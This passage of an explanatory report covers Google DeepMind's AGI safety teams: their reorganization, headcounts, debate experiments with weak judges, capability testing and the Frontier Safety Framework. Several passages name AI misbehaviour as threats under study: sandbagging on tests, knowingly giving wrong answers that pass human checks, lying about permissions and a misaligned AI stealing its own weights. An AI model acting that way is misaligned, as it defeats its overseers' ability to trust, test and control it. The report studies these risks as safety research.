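One of their methods was debate. A second copy of the model looks for a mistake in the report and points to one line that lets a user skip the password check. The first copy replies that another function prevents this. The rater now has to read two short pieces of code instead of the whole program. If the rater still cannot judge who is right, the debaters break the disputed claim into smaller ones, pick one they disagree on, and argue about that alone, repeating this until they reach something a person can check. Even if the rater never understands the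 whole program, a dishonest debater should lose more often than an honest one.

One reader of the August summary doubted that debate would work when the judge lacks the necessary concepts. The reader imagined an inventor with a box that supposedly produces endless electricity. A judge who has never heard of the conservation of energy is convinced after seeing the box produce a little power. The judge cannot test every possible machine, and the usual shortcut relies on the ideas the judge lacks. ASAT replied that the debaters could break conservation of energy into claims about its many past tests and the scientific consensus, and argue about one of those.

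The reader wanted to exclude appeals to scientific authority, since an AI might rely on ideas that no human expert yet accepts. ASAT conceded that this would make the debate longer, but it expected that judges could understand the debaters' concepts with enough time and explanation. It also planned to improve judges and debaters together, so that the gap between them never became very large. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of that gap, which nobody can measure for an AI that does not exist yet.

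Finally, suppose 100 people rate whether a picture made by one of Google's models is offensive, and 30 of them belong to the group it depicts. Of those 30, 24 (80%) find it offensive, compared with 6 (about 9%) of the other 70. Only 30 of the 100 raters object, so the picture would pass a majority vote even though most raters from the group it depicts find it offensive.

VOICES would be the natural team to notice this, because it worked on how to collect and combine such judgements. Rastogi, Mishra and colleagues (2025), who included Rieser, later found that people from different demographic groups differed significantly in how harmful they found AI-generated images. The differences depended on the context, and the results diverged from those of conventional evaluations. VOICES could tell Gemini Safety that an average was hiding a disagreement, but somebody at Google would still have to decide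 whose judgement the model should follow, because the ratings alone could not settle that.

### The reorganization of April 2024

While Google DeepMind was forming Dragan's organization, Google was also moving other responsible AI staff. In the April memo, Pichai told staff that the Google Research teams building AI models would join Google DeepMind, putting the work that needs the most computing power in one place. Google Research's Responsible AI teams would also move to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, a central team where it was investing more in AI testing.

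Pichai wanted to clarify who was responsible at each stage of building and releasing a product, and to improve the flow of information between models, products and users. The division is reasonable enough, since a researcher at Google DeepMind can object to training data before anybody uses it, while Trust and Safety is better placed to see what goes wrong in a finished product. Pichai did not discuss the drawback of moving the people who look for problems closer to the models, which is that they then work for the same lab as the people who want to release the models.

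The memo came soon after Google paused Gemini's image generation because it was producing historically inaccurate pictures, in which people of other races sometimes replaced white people. Pichai had called the images biased and "completely unacceptable". Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* gave the episode as background to the reorganization. Pichai did not mention the images in the memo, and presented all the changes as a continuation of a year's work to simplify Google and speed it up. The episode may have added urgency, but there is no direct evidence that it caused the reorganization.

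Pichai did not name the responsibility teams either. *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022) described two that existed in 2022: a technical research centre under Marian Croak, and Responsible Innovation, an operations and governance team under Jen Gennai. Together they had more than 200 people. *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Çakmakli, 2024) described a team of designers and researchers that was still inside Google Research in January 2024. Çakmakli's team and Croak's centre may have been among the teams that moved to Google DeepMind, and Responsible Innovation may have been among those that moved to Trust and Safety.

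A team could join Google DeepMind without joining Dragan's organization. Four months after the memo, Shah and colleagues listed only three teams under Dragan, none called Responsible AI. They also said they collaborated with "our Ethics and Responsibility teams", including on a study of the ethics of AI assistants that covered how an assistant might manipulate people. Some responsibility work at Google DeepMind was therefore separate from Dragan's organization, whether or not the people who moved in April were doing it.

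### Who was outside the organization, and Dragan's own manager

Trust and Safety, a central Google team, was also outside Dragan's organization. The company's review bodies, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Legg's AGI Safety Council, were outside it too. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes both councils as part of the company's governance. Other groups at Google studied how to make models robust or improve training from human feedback, but Shah did not count them as part of the technical AGI safety team in early 2025. He also left out Dafoe's governance team. Dafoe evidently had a second job alongside the ASAT leadership, but it is unclear whether the governance team was under Dragan.

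The clearest public evidence about reporting lines is from the December 2025 interview, in which Shah called Dragan his manager. Wiblin's listeners had asked whether ASAT could veto the training or release of a dangerous model. Shah said its role was advisory. If he thought something was wrong, he would take it to Dragan. If she agreed, she would take it one step up and recommend against the launch, but Pichai could overrule them both.

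Shah objected to the question's assumption that a safety team needs hard power because it is the company's adversary. He saw his job as giving decision-makers the right information. Under this arrangement, the effect of a warning from ASAT depended largely on Dragan's influence with the people above her, so it mattered a good deal who those people were.

Shah did not name Dragan's manager. Neither did Shah and colleagues in August 2024, or Pichai in the April memo. Demis Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind at the time and remained so until August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Dragan must have reported to him, either directly or through other people. The Information sells its subscribers a chart of the 24 people running Google DeepMind, last updated in September 2025. The company had more than doubled in size in the two years before that update, so even a complete chart would be weak evidence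 about August 2024.

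## How much the staff grew, and what the figures mean

ASAT grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to 20 August, when Shah and colleagues published their summary. These are the only growth rates the team has published. When a reader asked how many people that meant, Shah replied that it depended a good deal on who was counted as part of the team, and that any number from 30 to 50 was defensible.

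His count covers AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety, but not people working on present-day safety or adversarial robustness (making models withstand deliberate attacks). It therefore excludes Gemini Safety, the team responsible for the safety of Google DeepMind's main product. It almost certainly excludes VOICES too, because the reader had asked only about the two halves of ASAT. The figure of 30 to 50 thus understates the size of Google DeepMind's safety staff. Dragan's whole organization was larger, but there is no public figure for it.

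### From percentages to people

ASAT grew by 39% and then by 37%, which made it roughly 1.9 times as large in August 2024 as at the end of 2022 (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90). A size of 30 to 50 people in August 2024 therefore implies about 22 to 36 at the end of 2023 and about 16 to 26 a year earlier.

| Boundary | End of 2022 | End of 2023 | August 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 16 | 22 | 30 | 14 |
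| Wide | 26 | 36 | 50 | 24 |

Each row uses a single definition of the team. Comparing the narrow count for 2022 with the wide count for 2024 would suggest that ASAT had tripled, which nobody has claimed.

Shah knew who his colleagues were, but he gave a range of 30 to 50 because it was unclear which of them to count. He did not say who the doubtful cases were. They might have included interns, or somebody from another team who spent half the week on capability tests.

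The increases are net of departures. On the narrow count, ASAT could have gone from 22 people to 30 by recruiting eight and losing nobody, or by recruiting 14 and losing six. The team is also so small that four more recruits in 2024 would have raised its growth from 37% to about 55%.

### Growth before and after the announcement

The announcement of February 2024 cannot have caused the 39% growth of 2023. ASAT's predecessors were already expanding.

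The 37% is harder to interpret. ASAT grew that much in less than eight months, and at that pace it would have grown by about 64% over a full year. Growth did speed up in the year of the announcement, but the 2024 figure includes the first weeks of the year, before the announcement. In 2026 ASAT's hiring process usually took at least a couple of months, according to Farquhar and Shah, and the team's 2025 hiring post invited applications from people who could not start until much later. If the process was similar in 2024, some of the people who joined that spring had probably applied before the announcement.

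Dragan's appointment may still have helped, for instance by making it easier to get new positions approved. Testing that would require monthly staff counts, or at least the dates when Google DeepMind approved the positions, and neither is public.

### Growth without hiring

A reorganization can raise a team's headcount without anybody joining the company. In April 2024, for example, Pichai moved model-building teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind, which made Google DeepMind larger but did not change Google's total headcount.

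The same thing could happen on ASAT's scale. A safety team of 22 people that took over a neighbouring group of eight would grow by 36%, almost exactly ASAT's rate in 2024. If the eight were already testing models for dangerous capabilities, Google would have no more people doing this work than before, though they might do it better under one manager. If they had been working on advertising, Google would have eight more people working on safety without having hired anyone.

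Whether such moves inflated ASAT's growth depends on how Shah counted staff. He said he had chosen a specific but arbitrary boundary for the growth rates and expected other boundaries to give similar results, but he didn't say whether he counted people by their work or by formal team membership. The eight testers' transfer would appear as growth if he counted formal members, but not if he counted everyone doing the same kinds of work at each date, because they would have been included from the start.

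The growth rates offer a little evidence that Shah counted both of ASAT's predecessor teams throughout. Counting only one in 2022 and both in 2023 would probably have produced an increase much larger than 39%, unless the second team was small. The reported growth therefore probably didn't come from adding a whole team to the count, though smaller transfers could still have contributed.

### ASAT's share of Google DeepMind

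There is no reliable public total for Google DeepMind's staff in August 2024, so ASAT's share can only be calculated for assumed totals. A team of 30 to 50 people would be 1.2% to 2% of a company of 2,500, or 0.6% to 1% of a company of 5,000.

It is also unclear whether ASAT's share of the company's staff rose or fell. Google DeepMind more than doubled in the two years to September 2025, an average growth of at least 41% a year, which is close to ASAT's 39% in 2023. The periods overlap only partly, and some of the company's growth came from transfers such as those of April 2024. Still, ASAT may have nearly doubled in under two years while remaining about the same fraction of the company.

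A small share would not be unusual. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimated from public information that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of five very large AI developers, and less than 1% at one of them.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

In early 2025, Shah wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* that Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team than Google DeepMind. The size of OpenAI's team had varied drastically, he wrote, but he thought it had been about the same as Google DeepMind's before people began to leave. He gave no numbers for either company.

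*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by late August 2024, within a week of ASAT's summary. If the team had once had 30 to 50 members, as Shah's comparison suggests, roughly 15 to 25 would have remained, or slightly more. This range is only a rough indication because it combines a competitor's guess with a former employee's.

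Shah made the comparison to argue that his team was productive. By his count, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published similar numbers of AGI safety papers over 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI fewer. If Anthropic had more researchers, Google DeepMind had published more papers per person. Shah called this a "very dumb baseline", because it ignores the quality of the papers and all unpublished work. Leaving out unpublished work matters a good deal when comparing companies that expect their safety researchers to help with products.

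A later count produced much larger numbers, perhaps because it used a much broader definition. Olson (2026) wrote in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, gives her total as about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. It puts OpenAI's safety staff at around 200 and xAI's at two or three.

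Subtracting those leaves about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. If Anthropic still had the larger team, as Shah believed a year earlier, Google DeepMind would have had fewer than 85. ASAT could then have grown substantially since 2024, or not at all if Olson counted some of Gemini Safety. Mentat points out that the column does not define a safety role, which could mean alignment research, red-teaming, content moderation or policy. OpenAI's figure of 200 is uncertain for the same reason. The company may have rebuilt its safety teams after the departures of 2024, or Olson may have counted kinds of work that the former researcher did not.

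*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 620 people were working on technical AI safety. A staff of 30 to 50 would be 5% to 8% of that total. The estimate rests partly on what organizations publish, so it probably misses some people at Google DeepMind, which rarely publishes its practical safety work.

Spending might be a better measure than headcount, but Google has not published ASAT's budget. Shah was "pretty unsure" whether Google had spent more on technical AGI safety than Open Philanthropy, a foundation and leading funder of AI safety. For Google, he counted only the running costs of the team motivated by AGI safety. His uncertainty still suggests that Google spent a lot by the field's standards, even if the amount was small for Google.

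### Hiring in 2025 and 2026

ASAT did not publish another headcount when it advertised for researchers and engineers in February 2025. Shah said then that people were by far the team's biggest resource bottleneck and that none of its projects was short of computing power. He expected an increase in staff of up to 25% to be about ten times as valuable as the same percentage increase in computing power.

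Shah set the limit at 25% because when a team grows too quickly, another recruit can make it less effective. New people need training and supervision, which take up existing staff's time. ASAT had grown by 37% in less than eight months of 2024, so it had some experience of the problem, although Shah did not say how short a period would make such growth harmful. He expected to hire mostly engineers at first and then a more even mix, and said there would probably be no second public hiring round that year.

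Some of the new posts were in very small groups. Google DeepMind told applicants for ASAT's applied interpretability subteam that it would start with two people, the new hire and the researcher running it, so one more recruit would have increased its size by 50%.

ASAT's headcount understates how much research it was directing, because the team also supervised people outside the company. About ten of its members did substantial external mentoring, and in the year before the 2025 post they supervised around 50 researchers, who produced about 25 papers. That was at least as many people as ASAT had members in August 2024. These researchers could not do everything that employees could, since much of ASAT's work required access to Google's models or confidential information.

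By December 2025, Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI, though it had some open roles, according to the summary that accompanies Wiblin's interview with Shah. The comparison appears in a passage about jobs on Shah's team, so it probably refers more to safety staff than to the whole company. The summary gives no numbers, and hiring less than competitors does not mean that ASAT was shrinking. But if Anthropic's team was already larger, the gap was probably widening, unless Anthropic was also losing more people.

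Seven months later ASAT was recruiting for multiple roles across all its areas of work. Farquhar and Shah again gave no team size and did not say how many people they hoped to hire. They wanted to find excellent people and adapt the team to them, but said they had less freedom to do so than before because ASAT had taken on more ongoing responsibilities.

By then, counting only ASAT's staff no longer captured Google's frontier safety work very well. In August 2024 ASAT did much of that work itself, but *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes it as spread across a huge number of teams at Google. Suppose 20 people did this work in 2024, all in ASAT, and 60 do it now, 15 of them in ASAT. ASAT's share of the staff would have fallen from 20 people to 15 while the total tripled. A new headcount for ASAT alone would therefore be a poorer measure of Google's effort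 than the old one was.

### Unanswered surveys

The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, sends them a questionnaire that asks for these numbers directly. *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) reports that OpenAI returned it in summer 2025, but Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

For the next two editions, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to list each team working mainly on technical AI safety, to distinguish work on the safety of current products from research on future systems, and to give the approximate number of full-time technical staff, counting each person once. An answer from Google DeepMind could have shown the sizes of ASAT and Gemini Safety separately. Neither the Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, nor its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, contains an answer from the company. In the 2026 survey,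 Google DeepMind did answer other questions in the same section, stating for instance that it had fully implemented its published safety framework.

OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams in both editions but didn't give staff numbers. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, reported 20 to 30 people in December 2025 and "10+" in July 2026. The first figure covered its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, while the second covered a single Safety Center that worked on current products, so the drop doesn't show that Z.ai halved its safety staff.

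## What the organization's early work showed about its priorities

The organization's work in 2024 and early 2025 is a better guide to its priorities than its size is, but most of the evidence concerns ASAT. That team published often and gave its reasons, while Gemini Safety published little.

### Three bets

In their August 2024 summary, Shah and colleagues named ASAT's three "big bets" of the previous 18 months: amplified oversight, frontier safety and interpretability.

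The organization bet on amplified oversight because supervisors who can correctly judge a very capable model's work are less likely to train a model that poses a catastrophic risk. It worked on frontier safety because somebody has to find out whether a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, since a model too weak to cause one is not a catastrophic risk, however badly aligned it is.

Interpretability was a "potential enabler" of the other two. If researchers could read a model's internal activity, they might notice that it was failing a test on purpose or making an argument it did not believe.

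ASAT's interpretability researchers concentrated on sparse autoencoders. A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes this activity using a few features from a long list, each ideally with one meaning. Using fewer features makes the description easier to read but less accurate. ASAT published two designs that improved this trade-off, and found in blinded studies that their features were no harder to interpret. Its Gemma Scope tools covered every layer of two versions of Gemma 2, which ASAT considered small enough for academics to use and large enough to behave in interesting ways.

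The reasons for the three bets were unrelated to complaints about Gemini. ASAT was also willing to drop research that did not help with safety. It had studied grokking, in which a network suddenly becomes good at new examples long after it has learned its training examples almost perfectly. The researchers explained the effect and correctly predicted related ones, but the work mostly did not improve safety as they had hoped, so they decided not to put more effort into research of that kind.

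Shah and colleagues admitted that the three bets did not necessarily add up to a systematic way of dealing with the risk. They were already revising the overall plan, and the revised version came out in 2025.

### Debates with weak judges

Debate was ASAT's main method for amplified oversight. In theory, if both debaters are perfect, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems thought to be far too hard for the judge alone. But real models are not perfect debaters. A dishonest one can break an easy problem into many hard pieces, and an honest opponent may be unable to find the piece that is wrong.

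ASAT proposed a protocol called doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computation. But what counts as feasible depends on the length of an argument that a human could check in full, which might be enormous.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate in practice. Since the researchers had no superhuman AI for people to supervise, they used weaker models to judge a stronger one. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, served as judges. The researchers drew 128 two-answer questions from each of nine tasks and made about five million calls to the models.

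The researchers compared three main arrangements. In direct answering, the judge had no help. In consultancy, the researchers assigned one model an answer to argue for, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask the model questions. In debate, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds.

In five of the tasks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate gave most judges little or no help on these tasks.

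| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues thought the two middle rows were the most informative. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if debate had no effect. One p-value of 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence that debate helps.

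On three reading tasks, the debaters could see an article that the judge could not. Debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B on these tasks, but judges did even better when the researchers gave them the article. According to Shah and colleagues, theory suggested that debate should work almost as well as giving judges the article, or even better.

Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, but consultancy was easy to beat. The consultant's answer was assigned at random, so a judge who always believed it would be right half the time, the same as guessing. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On the five tasks without an article, that answer was right 84% of the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 84% while missing all its mistakes.

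The real judges behaved much like this. The consultant convinced them about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debate they caught far more of the wrong answers, though they also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. Catching the wrong answers matters more if the judge's verdicts are used for training, because a model rewarded for convincing mistakes will learn to make more of them. It also matters outside training because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

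To find out why debate failed, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument. The other 12 used questions from a test of truthfulness, and six of those questions were ambiguous.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the models argued well but judged badly, which fits the logic puzzles well. They planned to train the judges to imitate people better, and then to train the debaters through debate. The main idea was still untested, because debate is meant to train models, and Kenton and colleagues had only told existing models to debate. Shah and colleagues were also disappointed that stronger debaters made the judges only slightly more accurate, since debate has to improve as models do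 to work in the long run.

The study is fairly clear evidence of ASAT's priorities. ASAT used a lot of computing power on a method that no Google product needed yet, and then drew attention to the results that went against the method.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Frontier Safety's main study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, came out in March 2024. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described its design in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. The researchers built a set of tests, particularly for language models acting as autonomous agents, and tried them on Google's most advanced models. They also looked for ways to measure how close a model was to succeeding at a task it failed, and asked a team of expert forecasters to predict what future models would be able to do.

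Near misses can give early warning of a dangerous capability. Suppose a hacking task has ten steps and a model gets each step right 60% of the time. It will complete the whole task only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰), so 20 attempts will probably all fail. A later model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in about 11% of attempts, and one at 90% in about 35%. The danger would seem to appear suddenly if evaluators counted only completed tasks, but they could see it developing if they scored each step.

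The tests found no catastrophically dangerous model at Google. Dragan and colleagues wrote that present-day models were not capable enough to pose the severe risks, and Shah and colleagues thought the tests on Gemini 1.5 were enough to rule out extreme risk "with high confidence". ASAT was particularly pleased to have tested Gemma 2, an open model. Google can add a filter to Gemini after release, but it cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

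### The first Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. The framework was an attempt to work out in advance what the company would do about test results, which are of limited use without some idea of how to respond.

Researchers set each critical capability level (CCL) by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm in an area of risk, then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. The first version had seven CCLs in four areas.

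| Area | What a model at the CCL could do |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Obtain resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Biosecurity | Significantly help a non-expert to develop known biological threats |
| Biosecurity | Significantly help an expert to develop new biological threats that could cause a very serious incident |
| Cybersecurity | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organizations |
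| Cybersecurity | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks |
| Machine learning research | Significantly speed up AI research, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress at a leading lab |
| Machine learning research | Fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time their effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is a single measure that combines model size, the amount of data, computing power and improvements in algorithms. A sixfold increase corresponds very roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

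The safety buffer had to cover the gap between two rounds of testing. Suppose a model would reach a CCL at 20 units of effective compute, and Google tests it at 1, 6 and 36 units. A test that detected only the CCL itself would give no warning until 36 units, well after the model became dangerous. Google DeepMind therefore wanted tests that a model would pass while it was still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the CCL. In this example, the model would be able to pass by about 3.3 units (20 ÷ 6), so testing at 6 units would give the warning.

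Google DeepMind would then write a response plan based on the CCL and the test results. The plan could draw on two kinds of precaution:

- **Security** precautions protect the model's weights from theft. They ran from level 0, ordinary industry practice, to level 4, at which people generally cannot get at the weights at all.
- **Deployment** precautions stop users from getting at the dangerous ability. They ran from level 0, ordinary safety training and filters, to level 3, at which Google could be highly confident that nobody could reach the ability. Google DeepMind called the methods for level 3 an open research problem.

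If the precautions were not ready in time, Google DeepMind would either pause further deployment or development, or take other steps, such as designing a more precise test. The second option makes sense because a test designed to give early warning will sometimes trigger too early, but it also means that a triggered test would not necessarily lead to a pause.

The first version of the Frontier Safety Framework dealt mainly with people misusing models. It placed even the autonomy critical capability level (CCL) under misuse, and listed protection against an AI that acts against people on its own as a possible addition. ASAT existed largely because of this second risk, so its policy work was behind its research on the subject. Google addressed the risk in the next version, in February 2025.

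### One framework for all of Google

ASAT was proud that a small team had led a policy for all of Google. Shah and colleagues said that having many deployments affected whom they had to consult, how they carried out the policy and which precautions they planned.

One model might run a chatbot, an email assistant, a coding tool and a paid service for outside developers when tests show it is getting close to a cybersecurity CCL. Blocking all questions about breaking into computers might be acceptable in the chatbot, but it would make the coding tool useless to a security engineer checking their own company's network. In the email assistant, the larger problem might be deceptive messages sent to thousands of people. The developers' service might need checks on who its customers are. Each product has its own managers and engineers, and a determined attacker can misuse the model if any one team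 gets its safeguards wrong.

Testing is also harder because the FSF counts abilities that a model could gain from foreseeable fine-tuning or from software built around it. Frontier Safety therefore has to know roughly what product teams elsewhere in Google might do with the model. Restricting access to the weights may also mean changing tools that many other engineers use.

The acknowledgements list Hassabis, Legg, Dragan and Dafoe among the leaders of the work and thank Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, among many others. This suggests that the discussions reached Google's senior leadership, but the acknowledgements don't show how much time any of these people gave to the work.

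### The complaint that the framework had no commitments

The fullest criticism was *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which observed that the FSF often used the word "aim" and never used "commit". Its main objection was that the FSF did not connect test results to particular precautions. Google DeepMind had described several levels of security, but the FSF did not specify which one a model would need on reaching, for example, the first biosecurity CCL.

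The critic also found no promise to publish test results, no plan for testing models after release, and no clear statement of whether the rules covered models that Google used only internally. The last gap matters for the machine learning CCLs because a company could speed up its own AI research without releasing anything. But the critic thought the risk areas were well chosen and credited Google DeepMind with publishing tests and results for its recent models.

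One guess in the post was that Google DeepMind had hurried to publish before the AI summit in Seoul. The timing fits, since Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss the FSF there the following week. There is no direct evidence that the summit affected the framework's contents.

Shah and colleagues agreed that the FSF contained no commitments. They replied that the science was at an early stage, that best practice would have to change, and that the important thing was whether the work got done. They pointed to the tests they had run and reported for Gemini 1.5.

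A reader of their summary called the FSF "a list of vague IOU's". If the science was too immature for commitments, the reader asked, what would have to happen before it was mature enough? The reader wanted AI companies to state exactly what would make them stop.

ASAT's reply is convincing about the tests, because anyone could see that it had run them, but less convincing about what comes after a test. A commitment is most useful when the company would rather not keep it. In 2024 no model had come close enough to a CCL to make the precautions burdensome, so Google had kept its good record without giving up much.

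### OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team

OpenAI had made a public commitment of this kind, and it turned out badly. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it at very large scale. The team's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who had been one of DeepMind's early safety researchers. Unlike Dragan's organization, the team was separate from the work on making current products safe.

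In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. The pledge didn't include computing power secured later, so the team's share of the total could be far below 20%. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team would get 20. If the company used 1,000 units over the four years, the team's share would be 2%.

The team apparently did not get even the computing power OpenAI had pledged. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team's allocation never came close to the pledge and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for more. One source said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Tech Brew later cited a *New Yorker* report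 that the team received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote on 17 May, the day the FSF came out, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power.

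Google DeepMind does not appear to have published any similar pledge. The FSF, the post that introduced it and ASAT's August summary contain no commitment to reserve a share of the company's computing power for safety. By Shah's account, ASAT was not short of computing power in early 2025, so it may have been better supplied than a team with a famous pledge. But Google could cut ASAT's supply without breaking a promise, and outsiders would probably not find out. ASAT also depended a good deal on the influence of one person, Dragan.

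### Two readings of the consolidation

Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) noted that Google and Meta had also reorganized their safety and responsibility staff. The companies argued that safety work should take place throughout the business instead of in an isolated team. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to get resources and a say in company decisions. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in OpenAI's change but accepted that people had good reason to be sceptical.

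Google DeepMind did something in between. It kept ASAT as a dedicated team but put it under the same head as Gemini Safety.

On a favourable reading, this gave research on future risks a senior leader and a way to influence the whole company. The best evidence is the FSF, which Dragan helped to lead and announced under her own name. It applied to parts of Google that a research team in London could not have directed alone.

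On a less favourable reading, Google grouped long-term research with product safety while people were complaining about Gemini, so that it could describe everything from child protection to existential risk as one large effort. The urgent work might then gradually take people and attention from the long-term research.

The favourable reading would be much stronger if Google had delayed a profitable launch because of one of ASAT's tests, or had protected ASAT's staff and computing power during a crisis over Gemini. The second reading would be stronger if managers had moved ASAT's researchers to fixing embarrassing chatbot answers, or had approved only projects that would help the next release. Budget figures would also help, because if most of the new money went to Gemini Safety, the second reading could be right about the organization as a whole even while ASAT was doing well.

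The evidence from 2024 and early 2025 mildly favours the first reading. ASAT's researchers generally still chose their own projects, and they worked on problems such as debate that had little to do with the complaints about Gemini. But ASAT had made its three bets by early 2023, about a year before the organization existed, and the capability tests came out only a month after the announcement. The evidence shows that Dragan's arrival did not quickly push ASAT towards products, but not that the consolidation helped ASAT.

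### Whether ASAT should have worked mainly on current models

The reader who wanted current models to be ASAT's "bread and butter" argued that Google DeepMind's researchers could see both the models and the systems around them, and had enough computing power to try defences at full size. The reader added that most people use models from a handful of companies, so a weakness in one model affects many users.

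ASAT guessed that working only on product safety would slow its AGI safety research about tenfold. At that rate, 40 people working on product safety would advance AGI safety about as much as four people working on it directly. Even if the slowdown were only threefold, that would be a strong reason not to switch the whole team.

The disagreement is about how much current models resemble the ones ASAT was worried about. Shah and Farquhar later wrote that the team had avoided Gemini's day-to-day priorities partly because they seemed "poor analogies for future risks". By July 2026 they thought current models were probably similar enough for the work to carry over.

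## How the teams' work moved towards production, 2025 to July 2026

By July 2026 ASAT was working on the current Gemini models, which it had earlier left mostly to others. That month Shah and Farquhar described the team as "fully in the midgame" and more focused on "landing things in production", meaning getting safety methods to run in the models and products that Google uses. Two years earlier, half of ASAT had mostly produced papers and tools for other researchers.

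### The plan of April 2025

The revised plan that ASAT had promised in 2024 explains much of this shift. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divided the risks of severe harm into four areas.

| Area | What goes wrong | Example | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to do harm | A hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure | Yes |
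| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend | It gives answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human checks | Yes |
| Mistakes | The AI does harm without realizing it | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance | No |
| Structural risks | People, organizations or AI systems together do harm that no single one could have prevented | Competing companies all cut back on safety | No |

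Shah and colleagues left out the risk of mistakes because they thought ordinary engineering practices, such as testing and staged release, would make severe harm from mistakes unlikely. They also left out structural risks, which often require new norms or institutions that one company cannot create. The areas overlap. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights.

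The main defence against misuse is the FSF. Google has two lines of defence against misalignment. It first tries to train a model that does not pursue the wrong goals, using methods such as amplified oversight. In case that fails, it also limits the damage a misaligned model could do, by treating the model as a security department would treat an untrusted employee. As an example, Shah later told 80,000 Hours that an AI agent should not inherit all the permissions of the person it works for. He said it should have its own identity and ask for each permission separately, with a written reason that investigators can check if the agent turns out to have lied.

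Two of the plan's assumptions pushed ASAT towards production. Shah and colleagues thought it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so they wanted methods that Google could use at short notice. They concentrated on methods that fit the way companies already build models, although other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees if ready in time. They also assumed that AI would not improve in large, sudden jumps without a similar jump in computing power or research effort. If that is right, researchers can test their methods on current models, plan for the next few generations and leave superintelligence for later. Shah told 80,000 Hours that he usually looked between three months and five years ahead.

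### How the Frontier Safety Framework grew

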